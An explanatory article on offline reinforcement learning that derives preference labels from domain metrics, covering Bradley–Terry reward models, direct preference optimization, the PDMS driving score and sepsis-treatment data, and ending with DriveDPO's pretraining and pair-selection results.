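# Preference labels computed from domain metrics in offline reinforcement learning

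## Offline reinforcement learning and where preference labels come from

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, without trying anything out while it learns. It needs some signal of which behaviour was good. One such signal is the preference label, which records that one stretch of behaviour is better than another. In most research, people supply these labels. Some fields, however, already have scores for judging behaviour or its outcome, such as safety scores for driving, severity scores for patients and quality scores for translations. If a computer can calculate the score, it can use it to pick the better of two stretches, and so label a whole dataset without annotators.

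### Policies, trajectories and fixed datasets

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, where a state is a description of the situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) writes it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and each step gives a numerical reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

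*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 25,370 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It divides each record into four-hour steps. The state is a list of 48 measurements and patient details, such as blood pressure, lactate and age. The action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, so the policy chooses among 25 actions at each step. A trajectory covers at most 72 hours of one patient's care, or 18 steps. Driving trajectories are much shorter. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents one as a list of the car's future positions and headings, and its policy assigns a probability to each trajectory in a fixed set.

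Classical reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, the algorithm adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats. A bad trial is harmless in a video game but can kill someone in a hospital or on a road, and an untrained policy makes many bad trials. Levine and colleagues consider treating patients with a partially trained policy out of the question, and expect clinicians to find even a fully trained one a difficult prospect.

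Hospitals and car fleets already record a great deal of ordinary behaviour that offline learning can use, but the records lack rewards. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences without recorded rewards, names robotics, driving and health care as fields with plenty of interaction data where reward annotation is expensive or unavailable. A patient's chart, for example, does not rate the last four hours of treatment. Survival is the obvious substitute, but it is recorded only once, at the end, and does not distinguish survivors with severe complications from other survivors.

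### From comparisons to rewards

Comparisons offer a way round the missing reward, because it is often easier to judge which of two trajectories went better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two kinds of judgement. It gives each trajectory $\tau$ a total reward $R(\tau)$, the sum of the rewards of its steps, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between the totals:

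$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and a judge who follows the model prefers the first trajectory in about 73% of cases. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73% as 2.0 and 1.0, so we can infer differences between rewards from comparisons, but not their absolute level.

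Training uses the formula to infer the rewards from the known labels. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every state and action, and these rewards are summed over each trajectory. Training adjusts the network until the labels in the dataset become probable. In the example, a label in favour of the first trajectory adds $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the network's error, and a label in favour of the second adds about 1.31. The network therefore changes most where it gives a very low probability to the label in the dataset.

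Each label covers a whole trajectory and doesn't show which of 18 treatment decisions contributed to the outcome. The network can divide credit among the decisions only by learning from many trajectories that share some features and differ in others. It will tend to assign reward to any feature that regularly occurs with a winning label, whether or not that feature caused the better outcome.

### Training through a reward model

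Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) gave this approach its early standard form in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, credit an earlier paper by Shin and Brown (2021) with the first attempt at the offline problem. Shin, Dragan and Brown's pipeline starts from a dataset of trajectories without rewards, which may come from experts, mediocre policies or random movement. The program cuts snippets out of the trajectories and pairs them at random. It then trains several reward models on a few initial labels, and each model predicts the winner of every candidate pair. If a fraction $p$ of the models predict that one snippet wins, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the models split evenly. The program sends the pair with the most disagreement to a person for a label, retrains the reward models,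 and repeats the cycle for a set number of rounds.

The learned reward function then assigns a reward to every transition in the dataset, meaning every recorded step from one state to the next. This turns the unlabelled records into an ordinary offline reinforcement learning dataset, which any offline algorithm can learn from. No step requires running a robot or a simulator.

A few comparisons can be enough to train a good policy. In one simulated maze with a million recorded transitions, Shin and colleagues used fifteen comparisons to bring the policy close to its performance with the true reward, though fifteen were too few in a larger maze. In an open maze, where the dataset held only trips between random points, one of the researchers compared snippets of the trips, and the policy learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise, which no recorded trajectory had fully done. They also ran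 a pilot with six participants, and their best variant scored 122.6 in the larger maze, against 134.6 with the true reward. They had to choose their test tasks carefully because a constant reward does about as well as the true one on many standard datasets.

This pipeline suits metric labels because its parts are interchangeable. The reward model receives a pair and a label, with no information about who or what produced the label. Tan and colleagues follow the same steps with patient data, from pairs to a Bradley–Terry reward model to an offline algorithm, but they label the pairs by computing a comparison of scores instead of using human annotators.

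In the last step, an offline algorithm estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow it, and favours actions with high values. The records provide evidence about actions that doctors chose often, but the value of an action that none of them chose is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and the algorithm will favour those actions. In trial-and-error learning, the policy would try such an action and earn a low reward, and the estimate would fall. With a fixed dataset, the error remains. It also spreads, as Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, because the algorithm computes the values of earlier actions from those of later ones. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means giving low values to actions outside the data support, the set of situations and actions that occur in the dataset. Conservative Q-learning, which Tan and colleagues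 use, lowers these values during training, while implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating unrecorded actions at all. Wanjari adds a penalty that grows with the average distance from a state and action to their ten nearest neighbours in the data. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of conservatism as the dominant design principle of the field. Pessimism helps when the dataset doesn't show what an action leads to, but it helps much less when the dataset covers an action well and the labels overrate it.

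The learned reward itself can also be wrong. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *OPRIDE* that policies over-optimize learned rewards, meaning that training favors whatever the reward model overrates. They train several value estimates and use a smaller discount factor where these vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for language models, where a prompt $x$ takes the place of the situation and two answers take the place of the two trajectories. Their starting point is a familiar objective: earn a high reward $r$, but stay near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before preference training. A number $\beta$ sets the price of moving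 away from the reference. The policy that strikes the best balance has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference probability of each answer $y$, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

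$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, which is expensive to estimate. But it has the same value for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains of an answer's reward depends, apart from $\beta$, only on the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference:

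$$h(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The DPO loss puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula for both answers of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner of the pair, $y_l$ the loser, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the same logistic curve as before. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model can degenerate without this weighting.

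In the earlier example, a reward gap of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% preference. To represent that gap, the policy has to multiply the reference's odds of the winner over the loser by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move very far from the reference to fit a modest preference, while a large $\beta$ keeps it close.

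The reference policy partly serves the purpose that pessimism serves in other offline methods. A preference dataset is informative about the kind of behaviour it contains, so its labels remain informative for a policy that stays near the source of that behaviour. For the same reason, when the original starting policy is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fit a reference to the preferred answers in the dataset. Shang and colleagues apply the DPO loss to driving plans instead of sentences. Their driving scenes come from a fixed dataset, but each pair consists of plans proposed by the policy rather than recorded drives. A simulator scores the plans, so no car has to carry out a bad plan for it to be used as the rejected plan in a pair.

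### Who or what does the comparing

Both training methods take labels from any source. The literature uses four, and they differ a good deal in what a successful experiment proves.

Preference learning was originally designed to use human judgement. Yang and colleagues stress that this judgement is slow and expensive to collect. In medicine, it needs to come from clinicians, who have other work to do. Human labels are also not always clear-cut, and the format Kang and colleagues use includes a value for ties.

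Scripted preference labels are mainly used in benchmarks. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers for *B-Pref* because tests with real people would take too long. Each benchmark task has a true reward, which the experimenters hide from the learning algorithm. A script adds up this reward over each of two segments of behaviour and labels the segment with the larger sum as preferred.

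Metric labels come from a score that a field already uses to judge behaviour or outcomes. In Shang and colleagues' system, the simulator runs each driving plan and combines measures of collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort into a single score. That score and the plan's closeness to the human driver's path determine which plan in a pair is labelled as preferred.

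A language model, or a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, can also supply the preference labels. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a vision-language model two images from the dataset and a description of the task. They prompt it first to compare the images and then to name the better one, and they discard pairs without a discernible difference. They train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the labels, then use implicit Q-learning to train the policy. On a simulated drawer-opening task with a dataset of purely random movement, the policy succeeded in 91% of attempts, against 99% with the true reward and 4% for plain imitation of the dataset. They also used the method for a real robot-assisted dressing task. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward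 Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on labels of this kind, without a reward model.

The distinction between model judgements and metric labels is not always clear. Tan and colleagues also use a language model, but it grades each discharge summary separately on a written scale from 1 to 5, and the preference labels come from simple arithmetic on the grades. These labels therefore resemble metric labels. Fixed scores can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, whereas a model that judges pairs can produce this inconsistency.

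Scripted labels seem to be the kind most similar to metric labels, since in both cases a program computes two scores and picks the higher. But the many good results with scripted labels are only weak evidence that metric labels work. *B-Pref* evaluates the trained policy with the same reward that generates the labels, so before the experimenters add any errors, the preferred segment is by construction the one the evaluation would rate higher. Success in such an experiment shows that an algorithm can recover a reward from a limited number of comparisons, but not what happens when the comparisons favour the wrong behaviour.

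Lee and colleagues deliberately introduce errors into some labels. One of their simulated teachers flips a tenth of its answers at random, and another gives too much weight to the end of a segment. The algorithms they tested often performed poorly when labels were wrong. Of the teachers in the benchmark, the second is the most like a metric that misses something relevant. But its labels still draw on every component of the true reward, whereas a grade based on a discharge summary cannot reflect anything the doctor left out.

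A benchmark's hidden reward may describe the task poorly. *VLP* (2025) compared scripted labels with labels from a vision-language preference model on simulated robot-arm tasks. The model's labels produced policies that were comparable and in some cases better. The paper suggests this may be because the official rewards for pressing a button or closing a drawer do not represent those tasks accurately. Human labels also differ from scripted ones, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

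In hospital treatment and driving, there is no hidden true reward against which to check the labels. Specialists design a score to summarize outcomes or rank planners, and that score is supposed to track good treatment or safe driving. Training uses only the score, and only through comparisons between pairs. This raises the question of what a policy learns when its labels come from a metric.

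## Turning metric scores into preference pairs

Picking the higher of two scores is simple, but what a policy learns from the resulting pairs depends heavily on other decisions: what to score, how to merge several measures into one number, how to treat near-ties, which pairs to train on, and whether to keep the size of the gap between scores.

### What to score

The natural unit to compare is the one the metric was designed to score. A translation metric scores a finished sentence. A severity score describes a patient at one moment, so its user has to choose which moments to compare. In driving, the unit is a four-second plan. In the simulator that Shang and colleagues use, described in *NAVSIM* (2024), the planner produces one plan at the start of a scene, and that plan stays fixed. A simulated controller steers the car along it, updating ten times a second. *MORE* (2026) explains that the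 other road users follow their recorded paths and do not brake or swerve in response to the car.

The simulator can therefore score any number of plans for the same scene. A patient's record, however, contains only the treatment that the patient received, so the two treatment trajectories in a pair have to come from different patients.

The two trajectories in a pair should normally have the same length. Otherwise the longer one can get a higher total reward just by having more steps. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) assumes equal lengths throughout.

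### Combining sub-scores

Most domain metrics merge several measures. The driving score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, which takes its name from a rule-based planner that used the same kind of score to choose among its own plans:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Each sub-score lies between 0 and 1:

- NC, for no at-fault collisions, is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Otherwise it is 1. Some collisions do not count, such as those in which another vehicle hits the car while it is standing still.
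- DAC, for drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it stays inside.
- EP, for ego progress, is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone. The estimate comes from a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene, and the ratio cannot exceed 1.
- TTC, for time to collision, starts at 1. It drops to 0 if, at any moment in the four seconds, the car would hit another vehicle within a set time by keeping its current speed and heading.
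- C, for comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

*ReactDrive* (2026) still uses this formula with the same weights, and computes it for each scene before averaging over the benchmark. Labelling requires the scores of individual plans, because two plans for the same scene can't be ranked from the benchmark average.

For example, three plans for the same scene might all be comfortable and collision-free. The first covers 80% of the possible distance and keeps a safe margin, so it scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. The second covers the full distance but comes too close to another car, so its TTC is 0 and it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.583. The third leaves the drivable area, so it scores 0 regardless of its other metrics. The preference labels therefore favour the first plan over the second, and both over the third.

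Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving on Registers* that one failure in a multiplied term brings the whole score to zero, while averaged terms allow compromise. If the score were a plain average of all five sub-scores, a plan that leaves the road but is otherwise perfect would score 0.8. It would beat a plan that stays on the road, covers 80% of the distance and comes too close to another car, which would score 0.76. Under PDMS the two plans score 0 and 0.5, so the label is reversed.

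One drawback of multiplication is that a plan that puts one wheel over the edge of the drivable area scores 0, the same as a plan that hits a pedestrian. PDMS therefore can't be used to rank the two plans, although any human judge would prefer the first.

Changing the weights can also reverse the label for the same two plans. One plan covers the full distance with safe margins but brakes too hard, and scores 10/12, or 0.833. The other is comfortable and equally safe but covers only half the distance, and scores 9.5/12, or 0.792, so the first plan is preferred. With equal weights for progress, time to collision and comfort, the scores become 0.667 and 0.833, and the second is preferred.

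*NAVSIM* calls its weights robust because the top three entries in its 2024 challenge keep their ranks when the weights are equal. This is weak evidence that individual labels are robust, because a planner's rank depends on its average score over many scenes, and reversals in individual scenes can cancel out. Nearly all the planners in the paper also score close to 100% on comfort, so the comfort weight has little effect on their ranks. It can matter more for a pair of sampled plans if one is jerky.

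Kirby and colleagues' planner predicts each sub-score separately, so they could deliberately change the weights after training. For a later version of the benchmark with an extended score, they raised the predicted collision score to the tenth power and the predicted drivable-area score to the thirteenth. A predicted collision score of 0.95 then multiplies the total by 0.60 instead of 0.95. The reweighted planner did better on safety and comfort but made less progress. A designer who fixes the weights before labelling preference pairs makes the same kind of choice, but has to relabel the pairs and retrain the policy to change it.

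### Ties and small gaps

Exact ties are common with a score like PDMS. Plans that leave the road all score zero. Progress and time to collision have the same weight, so a comfortable plan that makes no progress and one that makes full progress with a dangerously short time to collision both score 0.583. The designer can discard such pairs or give them a label of one half. *DriveJudge* (2026), a paper on driving evaluation, discards pairs without a clear preference from a set with human-checked labels, leaving 862 pairs.

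A minimum gap extends this rule to near-ties. If the program keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.05, two plans that differ only in progress need a progress gap of at least 0.12. The minimum gap removes pairs whose order might depend on small simulation errors, but it also removes pairs with real, modest differences.

A minimum score gap offers less protection against sub-scores that jump. Two plans a few centimetres apart can fall on opposite sides of the TTC threshold, which makes their scores differ by 0.417. That difference easily exceeds any reasonable minimum, even if another car's position is slightly wrong in the data. Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) warn in *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* that errors in detected objects and maps can pass into preference labels in this way.

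Filtering can remove some noisy scenes before pairs are formed. *NAVSIM* removes scenes in which the human driver's path scores below 0.8, partly because a low score often indicates a faulty annotation, such as a badly placed bounding box. It also removes scenes in which holding speed and direction constant scores above 0.8. These scenes would presumably yield few useful pairs, since many plans score well in them.

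### Choosing the pairs

A program that scores 128 plans for one scene can form 8,128 pairs from them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls pair construction the central design choice for this family of methods, because the pairs are both the data and the supervision.

Pairing the best plan with the worst gives the most reliable label, since only a large error in the metric could reverse it, but the pair may teach the policy little. A plan that heads straight off the road differs from a good plan in speed, direction and almost everything else, so the model can fit the label by using any of these differences. Once the model scores the winner 5 points above the loser, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the label a probability of 99.3%, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a difference of 0.2, the weight is still 0.45.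 Training a policy to avoid a plan it almost never proposes also does little to improve it.

Near misses are more informative because the two plans share most features. If both follow the same lane at the same speed and only one clips the kerb, the label can only reflect the kerb contact. Shang and colleagues, who call best-against-worst pairs overly simplistic, choose as the loser an unsafe plan that lies close to the winner or to the human driver's path. The two plans still differ widely in score, so the pair can also meet a minimum score gap. However, such pairs lie right at the metric's thresholds, so a badly placed threshold will affect them most.

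Zhao and colleagues sample 128 plans for each scene and put the five with the best overall scores in a pool of winners. They select losers by type of failure, looking for plans that fail on some measures and pass others. The loser for time to collision, for example, causes no collision and stays on the road but leaves too small a margin. The loser for progress is safe but barely moves. The loss function compares the policy's average preference for the winners with its average preference for the losers.

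This post-training raised their planner's PDMS from 86.8 to 89.8 on a scale of 100. Ordinary good-against-bad pairs came within about 0.2 points at the same stage of training, so most of that gain doesn't come from the targeted losers. *NAVSIM* found that changing only the random seed gave a standard deviation of 0.56 points between training runs of a different planner, so a difference of 0.2 could be chance. Zhao and colleagues also report faster and more stable training with the targeted losers. The argument for near misses is convincing, but this comparison adds only modest support.

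*VL-DPO* (2026) uses up to 11 comparisons per scene, labelled by a vision-language model, and credits them with a richer signal than human labels that cover only three pairs. Once a metric has scored the plans, extra pairs take almost no extra work, but they are not independent. If the metric overrates one plan, that plan can be wrongly preferred to every slightly better plan it is paired with, so one scoring error can produce many wrong labels.

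Rankings can replace pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each selecting the best remaining plan. The survey describes one driving method that trains on rankings of several plans in this way.

### Keeping the size of the gap

A plain preference label records only which of two plans scored higher, so a pair scoring 0.917 and 0.916 gets the same label as a pair scoring 0.917 and 0.

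When human judges label a pair, their disagreement gives some information about the size of the reward gap, because the Bradley–Terry model infers a smaller gap the more evenly they split. A fixed metric always ranks a pair the same way, so its labels don't distinguish a tiny gap from a huge one. Without another restraint, the training loss keeps falling as the model pushes the two rewards further apart, whatever the original gap was.

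The designer can keep the size in several ways. One is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the gap, so that close pairs count for less. Another is to require a margin $m$ between the two rewards:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(\tau_w) - R(\tau_l) - m\bigr)$$

Here $\tau_w$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau_l$ is the other. If $m$ grows with the score gap, the model has to separate trajectories with very different scores by more than those with similar scores. Tan and colleagues use a weighted margin loss for their sepsis pairs. A third way is to replace the label with a probability, such as $\sigma(\text{gap}/0.2)$. A gap of 0.333 then gives a preference probability of 84%, and a gap of 0.001 gives 50.1%. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces that probability, so separating the trajectories further no longer reduces it.

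All these methods treat a gap of a given size the same everywhere on the scale, which is also a choice. In a training stage before DPO, Shang and colleagues take the logarithm of the safety score, which stretches differences among bad plans. The gap between 0.1 and 0.2 becomes 0.69, while the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.12.

### Using the score as the reward

Once a program has scored every plan, the scores already seem usable as a reward, so the reason for converting them into comparisons is not obvious. In driving, using the scores directly works well. Kirby and colleagues train one network to propose 64 plans and another to predict the simulator's sub-scores for each. The car follows the plan with the highest combined prediction. This planner reached a PDMS of 93.1, against 94.8 for human drivers. Predicting the sub-scores separately worked better than predicting the total, with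 90.0 against 88.2 on validation scenes.

The DPO-trained planners from Shang and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues scored about 90 on the same benchmark. They used different image networks, so the scores don't show which training signal is better, only that good results don't require preference labels. Shang and colleagues object that direct methods learn a separate score for each plan without training the policy's probabilities. Converting the score into preferences is easier to justify when the score is hard to use as a reward.

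#### Scores that do not divide into steps

Offline algorithms usually need a reward for each step, but many metrics give only one number for the whole trajectory. A plan that drives well for three and a half seconds and leaves the road in the last half second scores 0. The designer could assign the whole score to the final step, but the algorithm would then have to infer how earlier actions contributed to it. A reward model trained on preference pairs produces a reward for each step, assuming that the trajectory's value is the sum of those rewards.

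Gao and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which an agent can gamble or play safe. Gambling leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state otherwise. Playing safe always leads to a neutral state and is better on average. The dataset has four comparisons. A winning gamble beats the safe choice in two and a losing gamble in the third, and the safe choice beats a losing gamble in the fourth, so winning gambles are heavily overrepresented. The standard reward model splits the credit for a win between the good state and the decision to gamble, and gives gambling a higher reward than playing safe.

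Their remedy, Hindsight Preference Learning, makes the reward of an action depend on what happened next. It first trains a network on the unlabelled trajectories to compress the steps that follow an action into a short code $z$. The reward model then learns from the preference pairs with that code as an additional input, so it can reward a gamble that led to a win without rewarding gambling in general. To label the full dataset, the method averages over the futures that could follow each action:

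$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid s,a)}\bigl[r(s,a,z)\bigr]$$

The probabilities $p(z \mid s,a)$ come from the unlabelled data, where nine gambles in ten lose, so the reward for gambling falls. The paper's method is intended for human judgement, but it also suits metrics that depend on how a trajectory ends. It needs a dataset in which the possible outcomes occur in realistic proportions.

The example slightly overstates the danger. If a reward model recovered every trajectory's total exactly, any excess reward for the gamble would be offset by lower rewards for the states after it, and an algorithm that averaged over both outcomes would still value the gamble correctly. But neither the example's four comparisons nor most real datasets can determine the totals that precisely.

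Some metrics can be split into scores for individual time steps. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) predicts the chance of avoiding a collision with each road user at each time step, then multiplies these chances to get the plan's collision score. It treats the drivable area in a similar way. This is possible because collisions and road departures happen at a definite time. *SafeDrive* still scores progress, comfort and time to collision for the whole plan. Its planner collided in 61 of 12,146 test scenes.

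#### Scores that mean different things in different situations

A PDMS of 0.6 may be excellent in a difficult scene and poor on an empty road. In *NAVSIM*, a car that holds its speed and direction averages 79% on the original driving data and 22% after the easy scenes are removed. A network that learns the raw score has to learn both how hard each scene is and how good each plan is. When both plans in a pair come from the same scene, anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out.

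This advantage disappears when the two trajectories start from different situations. If one patient arrives much sicker than another, the comparison of their final scores partly reflects how sick each was on arrival, and turning the scores into a label makes this harder to see without correcting it.

#### Scores without a gradient

Training by gradient descent is simplest when the gradient of the score with respect to the plan can be calculated, but a sub-score that jumps from 1 to 0 has no useful gradient. DPO avoids this problem because its loss uses only the preference label, not the score. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable reward either, which weakens the case for converting scores into preferences. Kirby and colleagues also avoid the problem by training a network to predict the score.

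### What the conversion loses

The gambling example also shows when comparisons are a bad idea. Suppose a loss is worth −1, the safe choice 0 and a win 5. The gamble is then worth −0.4 on average, so the agent should play safe. If a win is worth 20 instead, the gamble is worth 1.1 on average and the agent should take it. The preference labels are the same in both cases, because a winning gamble still beats the safe choice and the safe choice still beats a losing gamble. The right action depends on the size of the reward, which plain labels discard. The same problem can arise wherever chance affects the outcome, including in medicine.

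In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study the opposite conversion, from preferences to rewards that any offline algorithm can use. They look for rewards between −1 and 1 that best explain the preference labels. If no state-action pair occurs twice in the dataset, each step's reward can vary freely, and a larger difference between the two trajectories' total rewards always explains the label better. The best solution is therefore to give +1 to every step of the preferred trajectory and −1 to every step of the rejected one. If a pair does recur, its +1 and −1 labels are effectively averaged, so a pair that appears in three preferred trajectories and one rejected trajectory gets 0.5. This labeling is no longer optimal, but it generally worked better in their experiments than training a reward model.

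In many of those experiments, the simple labels also did about as well as the true rewards, which suggests that the conversion can lose surprisingly little. But this may partly be because the tests were easy, like those Shin and colleagues had to avoid, where even a constant reward does well. The true reward is still the standard to match, so a designer who already has a sound reward for every step has little to gain from turning it into preferences and back.

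Metric scores can also serve as both a reward and a source of preference labels. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses rule-based scores as a reward over all candidate plans, and also to sort plans into desirable and undesirable ones for a preference loss that needs no pairs. It reports that preference training alone is prone to instability and drift. *VL-DPO* reports a similar problem with labels from a vision-language model. Preference training alone raised its planner's score for agreement with human preferences from 7.29 to 7.44, but also increased the average distance from the human driver's path from 3.11 to 3.79 metres. Combining imitation with human preference labels reduced the distance to 2.67 metres and raised the preference score to 8.01.

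## Training a driving policy on simulator-scored pairs

DriveDPO, the planner that Shang and colleagues published in September 2025, learns from PDMS in two stages. Pretraining uses the score directly, combined with similarity to the human driver. Preference training then uses the score to label pairs of plans that the policy generates.

### Pretraining on score and similarity

The planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 plans, each with eight points spaced half a second apart. To make the list, Shang and colleagues grouped the human drives in NAVSIM's training data into clusters of similar trajectories and took one representative from each. The network receives images from three forward-facing cameras, a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command. It assigns a probability to each plan, and the planner outputs the most probable one.

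The training set contains about 103,000 scenes. The simulator computes the PDMS of all 8,192 plans in each scene, which comes to roughly 840 million scores. The program also measures the distance $d(a)$ between each plan $a$ and the path the human driver took. With the weights that Shang and colleagues chose, 1.0 for the score and 0.1 for similarity, the target probability of a plan is proportional to

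$$\text{PDMS}(a) \times e^{-0.1\,d(a)}$$

A plan that scores 0 gets a target probability of 0, however closely it follows the human's path. Among the other plans, the score matters much more than similarity. A plan exactly on the human's path with a PDMS of 0.5 gets the same target as a plan with a PDMS of 1.0 that is about 2.5 metres from that path at all eight points. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these targets over 30 passes through the data.

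Shang and colleagues also trained the policy on each signal separately. In another variant, the network learned separate scores for each plan instead of one set of probabilities. All figures are averages over the test scenes, out of 100.

| Pretraining signal | No collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity alone | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
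| PDMS alone | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, as separate scores | 97.8 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 87.3 |

Surprisingly, training on PDMS alone gave a lower PDMS than training on the mix. The policy trained on PDMS alone made more progress but caused more collisions and kept smaller margins. The difference in progress is probably larger than it looks because, as *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* explains, the simulator sets progress to zero for any plan that causes a collision or leaves the road. Correcting roughly for these zeros gives progress scores of about 93 for the policy trained on PDMS alone and 88 for the one trained on the mix.

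Shang and colleagues attribute the aggressive driving to the missing human signal. The PDMS formula may explain why. Among comfortable plans that pass the checks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, PDMS differs only in progress, so the target favours the fastest plan, even if it passes narrowly. The simulator uses the exact future positions of every other car to score a plan, but the policy has to estimate them from sensor data, and a small error can turn a narrow pass into a collision. Human drivers usually leave more room, so pulling the policy towards the human path keeps it away from the thresholds.

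The rule-based planner that PDMS is named after also chooses its plans by such a score. It shows the same pattern, even though it receives the true positions of surrounding objects. It scores 89.9 on progress, 94.6 on collisions and 86.9 on time to collision, while human drivers score 87.5, 100 and 100 on the same metrics.

The ablation therefore shows a weakness of PDMS, which gives no credit for extra margin. A policy trained on PDMS alone has no reason to keep any. PDMS is still the more useful signal, since it alone beats human similarity alone by 4.7 points. The policy trained only on human similarity leaves the road in almost 9% of scenes, compared with under 3% for the policy trained only on PDMS. Imitation penalises deviations equally in all directions, even when there is a kerb on one side and an empty lane on the other.

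### Choosing the rejected plan

In the second stage, the current policy samples 1,024 plans for a scene. The preferred plan is the one with the highest target value from pretraining. The rejected plan $a_l$ is the one closest to the human's path $\hat{a}$ among the samples with a PDMS below 0.3:

$$a_l = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{PDMS}(a) < 0.3$$

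Suppose the human driver stops two metres behind a stationary car. A plan that stops two and a half metres earlier and one that continues two and a half metres further are equally far from the human's path, so imitation penalises them equally, but only the second hits the car. The selection rule can reject only the second plan, and the preference loss then lowers that plan's probability.

Almost every plan that scores below 0.3 hits something or leaves the road. A comfortable plan that avoids both scores below 0.3 only if it fails the time-to-collision check and covers less than 32% of the possible distance. A plan that tailgates another car at full speed and one that stops for no reason both score 0.583, so neither can be the rejected plan. The pairs therefore never penalise excessive caution directly, although the preferred plan usually makes good progress.

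Shang and colleagues tested two other rules. One chooses the low-scoring plan closest to the preferred plan rather than to the human's path. The other pairs the plans with the highest and lowest target values.

Preference training lasts ten passes with $\beta = 0.1$. It combines the DPO loss with the pretraining loss and a term that penalises the policy for drifting from the reference. The simulator score therefore still influences the policy directly as well as through the labels.

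### How much the pairs add

| Preference training | No collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Best against worst | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Rejected plan nearest the preferred plan | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Rejected plan nearest the human | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

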